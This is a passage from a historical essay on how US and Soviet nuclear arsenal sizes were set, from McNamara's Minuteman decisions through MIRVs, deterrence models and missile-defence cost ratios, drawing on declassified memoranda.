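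Smith also suspected McNamara of setting up a "straw man". The services' programme was a sum of opening bids, in which each service asked for its own weapons. For fiscal year 1963 the Air Force wanted 600 more fixed Minuteman missiles and no Polaris, while the Navy wanted 160 Polaris and at most 100 fixed Minuteman. By 11 September the Joint Chiefs had settled on a joint request for 300 fixed Minuteman, 50 mobile Minuteman and 128 Polaris. McNamara recommended 100, 50 and 96. He listed the joint request in his memorandum but compared his force with the opening bids instead.

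General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force Chief of Staff, objected for other reasons. In his *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961), LeMay told his civilian superior that McNamara claimed to reject minimum deterrence but came close to adopting it. He also thought the calculations overstated the Soviet threat. That was an odd objection from an Air Force general in 1961, but it fit his preference for counterforce, which looks like a better investment when the Soviet force is smaller and easier to destroy.

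Taylor's *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* (1961) reports that McNamara's analysis had convinced all the Kennedy advisers who reviewed it that the country did not need a larger force, and most of them that a smaller one would be enough. They questioned the need for 41 Polaris submarines threatening 200 cities when the 29 already on order could threaten about 150. The memorandum also warns that the public seemed to believe security required ever more missiles, and that winning support for even McNamara's figures might take a major effort.

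### Kaysen's comment of 1963

Two years later the Pentagon was planning for 1,200 Minuteman missiles by 1969. Carl Kaysen, deputy to the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, saw no reason why 950 would not be enough. The Office of the Historian's *October 1963*, a State Department list of documents, includes his 25 October note to Bundy on McNamara's plans, and the Office also published the comment (Office of the Historian, 1963).

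Kaysen started from the Pentagon's own estimates. Under expected conditions, an American force with 950 Minuteman missiles would kill 68% of the Soviet population and one with 1,200 would kill 71%, a gain too small to justify the extra 250 missiles. Under pessimistic assumptions the figures were 25% and 30%, so the case for the larger force depended on how seriously one took those assumptions.

Six things had to go wrong together, among them a larger Soviet force than expected, more accurate Soviet missiles and less reliable American ones. Kaysen assumed each had an even chance, which he thought gave too little credit to American intelligence. The chance of all six was then (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. Kaysen asked, "How much insurance against this unlikely contingency should we buy?"

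That calculation treats the six misfortunes as independent, which they may not have been. An intelligence service that had misjudged the number of Soviet missiles could easily have misjudged their accuracy too. But giving each worst case even odds greatly overstated its likelihood. Kaysen's figure is best read as a rough illustration that the Pentagon was insuring against something improbable.

The extra 250 missiles would not add much to damage limitation either. With good fallout shelters and enough warning to hit the Soviet forces first, they would reduce American casualties from 84.5 million to 81 million. They would also let the United States attack 865 urgent military targets instead of 685, but 685 was enough to cover every Soviet missile launcher, bomber base and submarine base. The larger force would cost about $1 billion more over five years.

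Then Kaysen compared the plans of three successive years.

| | 1961 plan for 1967 | 1962 plan for 1968 | 1963 plan for 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main justification | Controlled counterforce | Damage limitation | Assured destruction |
| American ballistic missiles | 1,987 | 2,163 | 1,972 |
| Urgent Soviet targets | 1,225 | 848 | 750 |
| Fixed Soviet missile targets | 925 | 612 | 550 |

(The missiles in McNamara's 1961 memorandum actually add up to 1,887, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The planned force hardly changed, even though the Pentagon had moved to a goal that needed far fewer missiles and had lowered its estimate of the number of Soviet targets. Kaysen wrote that this could mean McNamara had judged these numbers to be "the minimum the Services will accept".

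He dropped the matter anyway. A cut would save only $50 million in the next budget and would present "a target to Goldwaterism", meaning the followers of the hawkish Republican senator Barry Goldwater. He expected the Pentagon to respond by changing the rationale but not the figures.

### From 1,200 missiles to 1,000

The Pentagon revised its figures that autumn, and Kermit Gordon, director of the Bureau of the Budget, attached the new ones to a note to President Johnson. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* (Gordon, 1963) gives the standard of assured destruction at that date as 30% of the Soviet population and 50% of industrial capacity. Each cell below shows deaths first and industry second.

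| Minuteman missiles in 1969 | Expected conditions, November | Pessimistic, August draft | Pessimistic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% / 57% | 17% / 30% | 17% / 30% |
| 950 | 69% / 82% | 25% / 45% | 29% / 50% |
| 1,000 | 70% / 87% | not given | 30% / 51% |
| 1,200 | 71% / 89% | 30% / 51% | 32% / 53% |
| 1,400 | 72% / 90% | 33% / 55% | 33% / 54% |

Under expected conditions, the bombers, Polaris submarines and other missiles could meet the standard without any Minutemen. Only the pessimistic case required them. In that case, the Pentagon needed 1,200 in August to reach 30% and 50%. By November it needed 1,000, since 950 fell one percentage point short on deaths, but McNamara continued to ask for 1,200.

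Gordon suggested only a slower pace, with 950 missiles in mid-1967 instead of 1,000, and was willing to keep the goal of 1,200 for 1969. He expected three objections: that estimates of Soviet strength were uncertain, that most of the Chiefs had already agreed to a figure well below the Air Force's request, and that Congress and the public might not accept a budget with no further strategic buildup. Only the first objection concerned what the missiles could destroy. Keeny (1963) records in *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy, November 30, 1963* that McNamara had already turned down the Bureau's proposals, so the question went to the President.

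Major Smith found a different weakness in the Pentagon's reasoning. His *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy, November 22* (1963) points out that diminishing returns do not by themselves show when to stop buying. Buying more makes sense as long as the next missile is worth more than it costs. By the Pentagon's estimates, if the United States struck first, adding 450 missiles to 950 would save another 45 million American and West European lives for about $2.7 billion, which Smith calculated as roughly $62 a life. A planner who wanted to limit damage and believed these estimates would have to consider all 1,400 missiles worth buying. Smith thought it might be absurd to set requirements this way, but that this was where the Pentagon's method led.

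McNamara cut the goal to 1,000 in the following year's budget. General Earle Wheeler, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, protested in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* (1964), arguing that the United States should keep "a substantially greater assured destruction capability than the Soviets". This made assured destruction a requirement relative to Soviet capability.

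He raised it again when Johnson met McNamara and the Chiefs at Johnson's Texas ranch on 22 December. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964), McNamara explained at some length why a decision on the other 200 missiles could wait. The United States never bought them and ended up with 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles, half of what the services had proposed for 1967.

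### Spending

Strategic spending was falling throughout this argument. Smith's figures for offensive forces, which count the money the Pentagon was authorised to commit, fall from $9.11 billion in fiscal year 1962 to $8.53 billion in 1963, $7.53 billion in 1964 and a planned $5.33 billion in 1965. In the Joint Chiefs' totals, which also include defences, the decline continues to 1967.

Albert Wohlstetter used the longer record to attack the idea that the United States was in an arms race. His 1976 essay *Racing Forward? Or Ambling Back?*, reprinted in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), argued against scientists and officials who described American arms spending as an accelerating spiral. In 1976 dollars, the strategic budget was between $24 billion and $28 billion a year for seven years from 1956. From 1961 it fell by an average of 8% a year, reaching $7.7 billion by 1976.

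These figures leave out overheads, such as intelligence and communications, that the strategic forces shared with the rest of the military. Wohlstetter checked whether including them would show spending spiraling upward. Including them made the fall in spending smaller, but the 1962 budget was still nearly double that of 1976 by the Brookings Institution's method, and the peak was two and a half times the 1976 level by one of the Pentagon's methods.

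American strategic spending did not spiral in the 1960s, but diminishing returns may not be why it fell. McNamara's 1961 plan already had spending on offensive forces dropping from $9.3 billion in 1962 to $4.1 billion in 1967, while weapons on alert tripled from 1,390 in 1961 to 4,180. Taylor's memorandum gave the reason that a government buys a missile once and then has it for years. Missiles were also replacing bombers, which cost far more. For the price of one wing of B-52s with their tankers and missiles, McNamara could buy 250 Minuteman missiles.

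### A ceiling or a bargain

The number of missiles is therefore better evidence than the budget, and much of that evidence supports Kaysen's suspicion. In September 1961 McNamara recommended 1,000 Minuteman and 656 Polaris missiles for 1967, exactly the final force. He was still justifying that force by counterforce, and assured destruction only later became his main argument. The 656 Polaris missiles filled 41 submarines, which covered Burke's entire proposal. The United States thus built everything the Navy had thought sufficient, plus the Minuteman missiles and a bomber force. If the damage curve alone had set the total, it would surely have been smaller.

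But bargaining doesn't explain why the number went down in 1964. Even if 1,200 was the least the services would accept, McNamara still went below it over Wheeler's objection. Secretary of State Dean Rusk took the reason to be analytical. His *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to Secretary of Defense McNamara* refers to McNamara's study of what missiles beyond those needed for assured destruction could achieve, which concluded that the country could do without 200 of them.

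The timing suggests that both readings are partly right. The Pentagon's calculations had pointed to 1,000 since November 1963. McNamara's draft for the next budget, the one Wheeler protested about, is dated 5 November 1964, two days after Johnson beat Goldwater in a landslide. This may be a coincidence, since the Pentagon circulated such drafts every autumn. But most plausibly, the flat curve gave McNamara a good argument against every proposed addition, and politics determined how far he could press it. The argument capped the force at a fairly high level.

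The period when the Soviets caught up is a harder test. In 1961 McNamara had told Kennedy that he had "no intention of letting ourselves be seriously out-numbered" in intercontinental missiles. For years he did not expect to have to choose between limiting the American force and keeping it from being outnumbered. Wohlstetter checked 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that American defence secretaries gave Congress from 1962, and the middle of the forecast range was above the true figure only twice. Some of the restraint of the mid-1960s therefore rested on a belief that the Soviets would stop early.

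The Soviet Union kept building missiles, and by 1971 it had more than the United States. A government that sized its force relative to its rival's would have built more launchers. The United States stayed at 1,000 Minuteman and 656 submarine missiles, as one would expect if it thought it had enough. By then, however, it had begun to put several warheads on each missile.

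## Multiple warheads and attacks on missile silos: how arsenals passed the flat part of the curve

Enthoven and Smith wrote that the main reason for stopping at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 41 Polaris submarines and about 500 bombers was that this force had put the United States on the "flat part of the curve" (quoted in Oelrich, *Sizing Post-Cold War Nuclear Forces*, Institute for Defense Analyses, 2001). By their figures, going from 400 to 1,600 delivered equivalent megatons would destroy only one percentage point more of Soviet industry. Yet by 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union each had over 10,000 warheads for their long-range missiles and bombers.

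### From warheads delivered to warheads owned

A force has to be larger than the number of warheads that must arrive, and losses to a surprise attack are only one reason. A fuller calculation also allows for warheads that fail and warheads that defences stop:

warheads owned = warheads that must arrive / (survival × reliability × penetration)

Survival is the share of warheads left after the enemy's attack, reliability is the share of surviving warheads that work, and penetration is the share of working warheads that get past the defences. Suppose reliability is 0.8 and penetration is 0.9.

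| Share surviving the attack | Warheads owned so that 400 arrive |
|---|---|
| 90% | 617 |
| 30% | 1,852 |
| 10% | 5,556 |

The damage to Soviet cities is the same in every row.

McNamara's analysts considered a wide range of survival rates for Minuteman. In his 1966 memorandum, a thousand pounds of Minuteman payload that was on alert and reliable cost $6.2 million before any attack, $6.9 million after a light one and $62 million after a heavy one. The analysts must therefore have assumed that about 90% of the missiles would survive the light attack and 10% the heavy one. The same amount of Polaris payload cost $31.8 million in all three cases. On these figures, Minuteman was the cheaper way to retaliate as long as more than about a fifth of the silos survived.

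### The Soviet threat that justified Poseidon

In the 1966 memorandum, McNamara asked for $3.2 billion over five years for Poseidon, a new submarine missile that would replace Polaris on 31 submarines. Poseidon would carry multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which are several warheads on one missile, each aimed at its own target. He also planned to put MIRVs on 400 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

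He thought Poseidon much more effective per dollar than Polaris and called it insurance against a Soviet threat greater than he expected. In the worst case he thought worth preparing for, the Soviets would put six three-megaton warheads on each of their large SS-9 missiles. They would have 50 such missiles in fiscal year 1971 and 150 in 1973, enough to aim 900 warheads at the 1,000 Minuteman silos. They would also have 4,275 reliable missile interceptors by 1972. Fewer Minuteman missiles would then survive the attack on the silos, and a smaller share of the survivors would get through the interceptors.

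McNamara considered this combination unlikely. It would cost the Soviets about $30 billion over five years, roughly 40% more than they were already spending on strategic forces. American intelligence had seen no sign of a Soviet MIRV programme, and the one probable missile defence, around Moscow, was expected to have 16 to 32 launchers in 1967 or 1968. But he warned that the United States might not detect a MIRV programme until about three years before the Soviets deployed MIRVs in large numbers. If Poseidon took longer than that to build, he had to start building it before there was any evidence that he needed it.

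He declined for the time being to commit to such other precautions as ten additional Poseidon submarines, interceptors to protect Minuteman, or missile ships disguised as merchant vessels. He also expected enough bombers to survive to deliver the whole payload required for assured destruction by themselves. Poseidon was therefore a precaution against an unlikely failure of the missiles, which the bombers could already have made up for.

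The forces the United States built as insurance also looked threatening to Moscow. McNamara estimated that a very cautious Soviet planner would expect a force built around the SS-9s to kill less than 10% of Americans after an American first strike. The Soviets would then have to disperse their missiles, defend them or make them mobile. McNamara welcomed this because it would use up money they could otherwise spend on MIRVs or interceptors, but he acknowledged that they could also respond by enlarging their budget.

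### What MIRVs changed

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80% chance of destroying it. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all 1,000 will destroy 800 missiles and have none left, while the victim still has 200. If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can destroy the same 800 by firing 334 missiles. It keeps 666 missiles with 1,998 warheads, against the victim's 200 missiles with 600.

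The economists Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, measured this advantage by the number of enemy warheads that one attacking warhead can expect to destroy:

*f* = chance of destroying the silo × number of warheads in the silo

In the example, *f* is 0.8 with one warhead per missile and 2.4 with three. When *f* is above 1, the attacker destroys more warheads than it uses. The warheads in the formula are the victim's, so a country that puts MIRVs in its own silos makes them more attractive targets.

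Better accuracy also raises *f*. McNamara assumed that half of the SS-9 warheads would land within 2,000 feet of their targets in 1971, and within 1,500 feet from 1972. This distance is called the circular error probable (CEP). The chance that a warhead lands within a distance *r* of its target is 1 − 0.5^((*r*/CEP)²). If an explosion within 2,500 feet destroys a silo, improving the CEP from 2,000 to 1,500 feet raises the chance of destroying it from 66% to 85%. To get the same gain from a bigger explosion, the Soviets would have needed about 2.4 times the yield, because the blast radius grows only with the cube root of yield.

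MIRVs did much less for attacks on cities. A Minuteman II carried one warhead of about 1.2 megatons, or 1.13 equivalent megatons. A Minuteman III carried three warheads of about 170 kilotons each, or 0.92 equivalent megatons in total. The newer missile could hit three separate targets but would destroy slightly less area. So although the number of American warheads rose several times over, the capacity to destroy cities did not rise nearly as much. The extra warheads mainly helped to overwhelm interceptors and hit more separate targets, including silos.

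### When two arsenals can stop growing

Brito and Intriligator also built a model of when each of two countries can deter the other. Zagare and Kilgour (2000), in *Perfect Deterrence*, explain it with a graph that plots one country's missiles against the other's. In the model, country A deters country B if A's second-strike capability is large enough to inflict unacceptable casualties on B.

A simplified version needs only two quantities, *f* and *C*, the number of warheads a country must have left in order to deter. If B fires all its warheads at A's missiles, A loses *f* warheads for each one that B fires. The conditions for mutual deterrence are then:

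A's warheads ≥ *C* + *f* × B's warheads

B's warheads ≥ *C* + *f* × A's warheads

If the two arsenals are equal, each must have at least *C*/(1 − *f*) warheads. Suppose *C* is 400.

| *f* | Warheads each side needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 800 |
| 0.8 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 4,000 |
| 1 or more | no number is enough |

The requirement stays fixed at 400 delivered warheads, but the arsenal needed to meet it grows without limit as *f* approaches 1. Past that point, each new warhead increases the threat to the rival more than it improves its owner's ability to survive. Two countries with equal silo-based forces cannot both be secure.

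Brito and Intriligator use the term "cone of mutual deterrence" for the combinations of arsenals that satisfy both conditions. With very small arsenals, neither side could retaliate effectively, so each has a reason to attack first. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) concluded that an arms race can lead to peace and disarmament can lead to war, depending on where the two sides begin and end. More missiles of the same kind can move both countries into the cone, but better accuracy can move them out of it.

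Submarines change the result because an attacker can't find most of them. A country with 400 deliverable warheads at sea meets the condition no matter how vulnerable its silos are. Silo vulnerability was therefore a reason to worry about the silos, and perhaps to retire them, but it did not make mutual deterrence impossible.

A country safely inside the cone needs no more weapons for deterrence, but it may still buy them. The 1974 paper treats this as a choice between weapons and consumption. Each extra missile eventually adds less to security, while the consumption given up to pay for it becomes more valuable. Brito and Intriligator proved that under these assumptions there are finite arsenals at which neither country wants to build more, and that the two countries will settle there if each responds only to the weapons its rival has now. If governments instead predict the rival's future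 forces from how fast its arsenal is growing, the arsenals may not settle. McNamara made this kind of prediction when he ordered Poseidon in response to what the Soviets might have in 1973.

The model assumes that each country wants to attack and holds back only because of the losses it expects. Zagare and Kilgour reject the larger theory of deterrence it belongs to, on logical and empirical grounds. The United States had a huge nuclear lead in the 1950s and didn't attack, so the edge of the cone doesn't mark the point where war starts. It is more useful as a guide to what a frightened planner will ask for.

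### Nixon's sufficiency and the target lists

When Nixon took office in 1969, assured destruction was not in doubt. A White House staff study from that February, published in Burr (2005), *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People*, estimated that into the early or mid-1970s American forces could kill 40% of the Soviet population, or 90 million people, even after a Soviet first strike. McNamara's standard for assured destruction had been 20 to 25%.

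Nixon's 1971 explanation to Congress, reprinted as *The Doctrine of Strategic Sufficiency*, gave "sufficiency" two meanings. Militarily, it meant enough force to deter an attack, and politically, enough to keep the United States and its allies from being coerced. The political meaning depended on how American forces compared with Soviet ones, and Nixon said that planning forces solely around a "finite" capacity to kill would be inconsistent with it.

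He did accept part of McNamara's reasoning. Small numerical advantages had little military relevance, he said, and an attempt to gain a large one would set off a pointless race because both sides would pay to restore the balance. He pointed out that the United States had not added missiles or bombers but was hardening its silos, building missile defences and deploying MIRVs, which would let each surviving missile hit more targets. He assured the Soviets that American MIRVs lacked the numbers, accuracy and yield to threaten their silos. In the same passage he warned that accurate MIRVs on the SS-9 could threaten American silos. Soviet planners could not count on American MIRVs staying inaccurate, and the MIRVs did later become more accurate.

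Nixon's four criteria governed what the United States bought. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, they were the only formal presidential guidance on nuclear policy outside the arms talks. The war plan, known as the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), followed a separate policy that the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs approved. The plan's most important task was to destroy Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces.

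Burr gives the number of weapons and targets in the 1971 plan. These are the options for striking before the enemy did:

| Targets | Installations | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces and high-level command centres outside cities | 1,700 | 3,200 |
| The same, plus conventional forces outside cities | 2,200 | 3,500 |
| The same, plus nuclear forces in cities and 70% of urban industry | 6,500 | 4,200 |

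Nuclear forces and command centres outside cities took up 3,200 of the 4,200 weapons, nearly two for each installation. Adding everything in the cities required only 700 more, partly because some of those targets were next to each other. Most of these weapons would have had no target if the planners had needed only to ruin cities.

The list of nuclear targets also grew as the Soviet Union built missiles. In 1963 the Pentagon expected about 750 urgent Soviet targets in 1969. The 1971 list of 1,700 installations included Chinese targets and command centres, so the two are not strictly comparable, but by then the Soviets had also added far more silos than the Pentagon had expected. At two warheads per silo, each new single-warhead Soviet missile gave American planners a reason to ask for two more warheads, and for still more if they expected a Soviet first strike to destroy some of their own.

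Counterforce absorbed most of the weapons in the plan but would have saved few American lives. An official review that Burr dates to January 1972 concluded that American forces "cannot destroy a significant part of the Soviet nuclear delivery capability" and therefore could not significantly limit the damage to the United States and its allies. The same forces could damage 70% of the war-supporting economic targets in the Soviet Union and China.

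Plans for attacking industry also expanded when planners began counting individual facilities instead of whole cities. One large bomb might be enough for a city, but hitting its power plants, refineries and barracks separately takes many smaller ones. Oelrich writes that in the 1970s the Pentagon wanted to delay Soviet recovery so that the United States would recover first, which meant attacking industry in much greater depth. He cites the strategist Desmond Ball's claim that the target database for a later war plan at one point contained 50,000 potential targets.

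### More warheads on the same number of missiles

The Soviet Union had between 310 and 364 intercontinental missile launchers in 1966. McNamara expected it to have between 660 and 1,000 in 1971, but by then it had around 1,500. A 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers on both sides but set no limit on warheads, while a companion treaty limited missile defences.

| | US land-based missiles | US submarine missiles | Soviet land-based missiles | Soviet submarine missiles |
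|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 934 | 512 | 310–364 | 121–136 |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 656 | 1,618 | 740 |
| 1990 | 1,000 | 672 | 1,398 | 940 |

Between 1972 and 1990 the number of missile launchers barely changed on either side, going from 1,710 to 1,672 in the United States and from 2,358 to 2,338 in the Soviet Union. The 1972 Soviet figure includes launchers still under construction. But by 1990, under the counting rules the two governments had agreed on, American missiles carried 8,210 warheads and Soviet missiles carried 9,416. With bombers included, the totals were 10,563 and 10,271.

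Much of the competition between the two countries had moved into the number, accuracy and reliability of their warheads, so someone counting only launchers could wrongly conclude that both were content to stop at the level they had reached.

### Why the growth went on

Insurance explains the Soviet buildup before 1972 well. A Soviet planner who expected only a tenth of the force to survive an American attack would want ten times as many missiles as retaliation required, and the Soviets started far behind. Insurance also explains the American decision to develop MIRVs. But although the 1972 treaty ruled out the thousands of Soviet interceptors that McNamara had feared, the United States still converted all 31 submarines and put MIRVs on 550 Minuteman missiles, 150 more than McNamara had planned for 1972.

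Defenders of the programme could reply that the other half of the threat did arrive. In the mid-1970s the Soviets began to deploy MIRVs, and they eventually had 308 SS-18s, the successors to the SS-9, with up to ten warheads each. These missiles alone could carry enough warheads to aim almost three at every American silo. But by then American submarines carried thousands of warheads that the SS-18s could not reach.

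As further insurance, American planners wanted each part of the triad (land-based missiles, submarine missiles and bombers) to be able to deter on its own, in case the Soviets found a way to neutralize the other two. Oelrich estimates that this roughly tripled the force. Three separate forces that each deliver 400 warheads at 30% survival would need about 5,600 in total, so very cautious planning could explain perhaps half of the 1990 arsenal, even if planners had no interest in attacking silos.

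Counterforce explains why both sides made their missiles so accurate, which insurance does not. Missiles intended only for retaliation against cities do not need to land within a few hundred feet of a silo, yet the Pentagon upgraded most of its strategic weapons to attack such targets. The Soviets did much the same. In *Hope Springs Eternal*, a dissertation based on archives, Milne (2017) found that neither government ever settled on the view that mutual vulnerability was permanent. The technical basis for a durable balance existed by the early to mid-1960s, but each side kept trying to escape it by building weapons or changing its strategy, and officials kept paying for something other than the damage that the damage curve measures.

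Alliances gave the United States a particular reason to want counterforce. An American president's threat to destroy Soviet cities in response to an invasion of West Germany might not be believed, because the Soviets would then destroy American cities. A threat to strike Soviet missiles first was more believable, but only if the strike would do some good. The defence of Europe was also the main reason the United States built short-range nuclear weapons for use against troops and supply lines. By Burr's account, it had nearly 13,000 tactical nuclear weapons overseas in 1971. Oelrich points out that if each small warhead is meant for a formation of ten tanks and the enemy has tens of thousands of tanks, thousands of warheads are needed.

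The military services also had their own preferences. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*, General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the Strategic Air Command, doubts that the military ever espoused assured destruction and says, "Our philosophy has always been counterforce". Brito and Intriligator suggest that the Air Force may have favoured counterforce because its bombers and land-based missiles were suited to it, and the Navy attacks on cities because its submarine missiles were suited to those. But if service ambitions had been decisive, the Air Force would surely have got more than 1,000 Minuteman missiles. And by 1990 the Navy, which had once argued for a small deterrent, had more than half of the American warheads.

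Prestige is the hardest motive to separate from the rest. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, later wrote that American superiority would have been of only marginal value in a nuclear war, but that losing it had affected how allies and others saw the United States. Oelrich objects that if both sides want to appear superior, each will always have a reason to build more weapons. The United States did accept fewer launchers than the Soviet Union in 1972, though it was well ahead in warheads. By 1990 the two countries' warhead totals were within 3% of each other. Countries with such different cities, allies and coastlines would be unlikely to reach nearly the same number if each were building to a fixed requirement. The match fits a concern for equality much better, although the pursuit of counterforce would also have tied the size of each arsenal to the other's.

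The most plausible account is that caution and counterforce reinforced each other. When one side prepared to destroy silos, the other had to assume that fewer of its weapons would survive an attack, so it built more for safety, which gave the first side more to destroy. Because both sides started from reasonable fears, they could build up without believing that killing more civilians would deter better.

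### Gorbachev's "reasonable sufficiency"

Mikhail Gorbachev told the Soviet Communist Party congress in February 1986 that the country should limit its military power to "reasonable sufficiency". He added that the actions of the United States and its allies would still affect that limit, so at this stage his idea of sufficiency was partly relative, like Nixon's.

He went further in practice. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In December 1988 he announced that Soviet forces would shrink by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks without waiting for the West to do the same. A government that insisted on matching its rival would have rejected both the unequal missile cuts and the unilateral troop and tank cuts.

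Gorbachev was more careful with long-range nuclear weapons, which he cut only by agreement and on equal terms. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991 limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. That autumn President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded with similar cuts.

Diminishing returns alone cannot explain this timing. The curve had been flat since the 1960s, but the large cuts came only when the Soviet economy was in serious trouble and the political conflict was ending. Even then, the 1991 treaty allowed each side 6,000 warheads under its counting rules, fifteen times the number McNamara had wanted to deliver.

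## Missile defence and the cost of overcoming it, from Nike-X to Golden Dome

A good enough missile defence could undo saturation by stopping most of the warheads a country had expected to reach their targets. Whether the defender can sustain this depends largely on the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other spends.

### How the ratio works

Suppose an attacker's missile costs $20 million and carries one warhead. The defender fires two interceptors at each warhead, at $5 million apiece, and spends another $5 million per warhead on radar to guide them. Stopping a warhead therefore costs $15 million, or 75 cents for every dollar the attacker spent on the missile. A $3 billion defence can stop 200 warheads, and the attacker must spend $4 billion on 200 more missiles to get as many warheads through as before.

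Now suppose the attacker adds nine decoys to each missile for $5 million. The defender can't tell the decoys from the warhead on radar, so it has to shoot at all ten objects. Stopping one missile then costs $150 million, six times the $25 million cost of the missile and its decoys. Twenty of these missiles, costing $500 million, would exhaust the same $3 billion defence.

At a cost ratio of 6 to 1, the defender can't reduce the attacker's capability below assured destruction unless it is willing to spend six times as much as the attacker. At 0.75 to 1 the defender might succeed, but an attacker that cared enough would pay the $4 billion. The outcome also depends on what each side can afford and how much it wants the result.

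### The damage-limiting studies of 1964

In *Damage Limiting* (1964), Pentagon analysts calculated the ratio for a combination of shelters, anti-aircraft missiles, strikes on Soviet missiles before launch, and Nike-X, a system of radars and missile interceptors that the Army was developing. The parts depended on each other, because the Soviets could send bombers against a city defended only against missiles, or missiles against a city defended only against bombers.

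Shelters came first because the cheapest ones saved so many people. The figures below are for 400 Soviet missiles aimed at American cities.

| Shelter programme | Total cost | Population surviving | Cost of each added percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 30% | |
| 70 million fallout spaces | $0.07 billion | 38% | $9 million |
| 230 million fallout spaces | $5.8 billion | 52% | $410 million |
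| Blast shelters added in the 22 largest urban areas | $16.2 billion | 58% | $1.7 billion |
| Blast shelters added in the 100 largest | $22.4 billion | 60% | $3.1 billion |

Interceptors also had diminishing returns. With the full fallout programme in place, defending the first 15 urban areas cost $9.3 billion and saved another 6% of the population. Going from 30 areas to 60 cost $12.7 billion and saved another 4%. One reason was that the Soviets could attack undefended towns instead. The analysts assumed that an attacker who knew where the interceptors were would do this until the remaining undefended towns were hardly worth a missile.

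The cost of keeping up with a growing Soviet force depended on how much the United States wanted to protect. The analysts priced a reliable Soviet missile at $25 million.

| Share of American industry surviving | American cost to offset one more Soviet missile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $80 million | 3.2 to 1 |
| 60% | $140 million | 5.6 to 1 |
| 70% | $260 million | 10.4 to 1 |
| 80% | $500 million | 20 to 1 |

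These figures cover only shelters, interceptors and anti-aircraft missiles. Including strikes on Soviet missile sites greatly improved the ratio, because the analysts assumed three missiles at each site, and one American warhead might destroy all three. With strikes included, saving 60 to 70% of industry cost the United States about 90 cents for each additional Soviet dollar. If the Soviets put each missile at its own site, the figure rose to between $2 and $3.

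In one package the analysts detailed, the United States would spend $28.1 billion to save 60% of its industry from a Soviet force of 750 missiles: $14.3 billion on interceptors for 25 urban areas, $7.4 billion on about 1,000 Minuteman missiles to attack Soviet sites, $5.8 billion on shelters and $0.6 billion on anti-aircraft missiles. The Soviet force would cost about $15 billion.

McNamara asked for a fuller analysis, and the armed services spent the summer on it. The result, *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964), added fighter aircraft and anti-submarine forces to the package. It also contains a clear example of diminishing returns. If one warhead has a 90% chance of destroying a silo, a second warhead aimed at the same silo raises that chance by only nine percentage points. Each unit of Soviet payload destroyed by the second warhead therefore costs ten times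 as much as one destroyed by the first.

Anti-submarine warfare was an exception because its returns fell, then rose again once the Navy had bought enough underwater listening equipment for its ships and aircraft to work well together. The analysts thought about $14 billion could neutralize most of a Soviet submarine force of the expected type, but the cost would be several times higher if the submarines became quieter and their missiles flew farther.

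With everything combined, the ratio looked much better for the United States than it had in January. Against a $37 billion Soviet force, the analysts found:

| American population surviving | American dollars per Soviet dollar |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0.6 |
| 70% | 0.8 |
| 80% | 1.2 |
| 85% | 1.4 |

They concluded that the United States could keep a significant ability to limit damage at reasonable cost. But if the two sides spent equally, only 70 to 75% of Americans would survive. The 50 to 60 million deaths would still meet McNamara's standard for Soviet assured destruction.

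The table also assumes that the United States strikes first and the Soviets retaliate with what is left. If the Soviets fired their whole force at American cities first, about another 14% of the population would die, because the money spent on attacking silos would be wasted.

The cost ratio was worse for the Soviets, who would have had to spend $45 billion to save 70% of their people from a $14.4 billion American force, a ratio of 3.2 to 1. Much of this American advantage arose because the study ignored money the United States had already spent on its missiles and submarines. The gap became much smaller when the analysts priced both sides' forces as new and left out anti-submarine warfare.

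### Defending 25 cities or 50

By late 1966 the Soviets were building a missile defence around Moscow, Congress had voted money for Nike-X that the Pentagon had not requested, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to deploy the system. In *Production and Deployment of the Nike-X*, McNamara gave Johnson two options for protecting cities against a Soviet attack. Both used 1,200 long-range Spartan interceptors to cover the whole country. They differed mainly in the number of Sprints, short-range interceptors that would catch warheads inside the atmosphere. The Sprints in the larger option covered 50 cities in this memorandum and 52 in the one on strategic forces that McNamara had drafted shortly before.

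| | No new defence | 25 cities | 50 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint interceptors | 0 | 1,100 | 7,300 |
| Investment in Nike-X | $0 | $9.9 billion | $19.4 billion |
| American deaths if the Soviets strike first | 100 million | 15 million | 10 million |
| The same, after a Soviet response | 100 million | 90 million | 75 million |
| American deaths if the United States strikes first | 80 million | 15 million | 5 million |
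| The same, after a Soviet response | 80 million | 75 million | 70 million |

McNamara envisaged the Soviets responding to the smaller defence with 200 new mobile missiles, or to the larger one with 650. He estimated that this would cost them about $10 billion or $20 billion, respectively, over ten years. He thought it virtually certain that they would pay, and he expected the American system to cost 50 to 100% more than the estimate.

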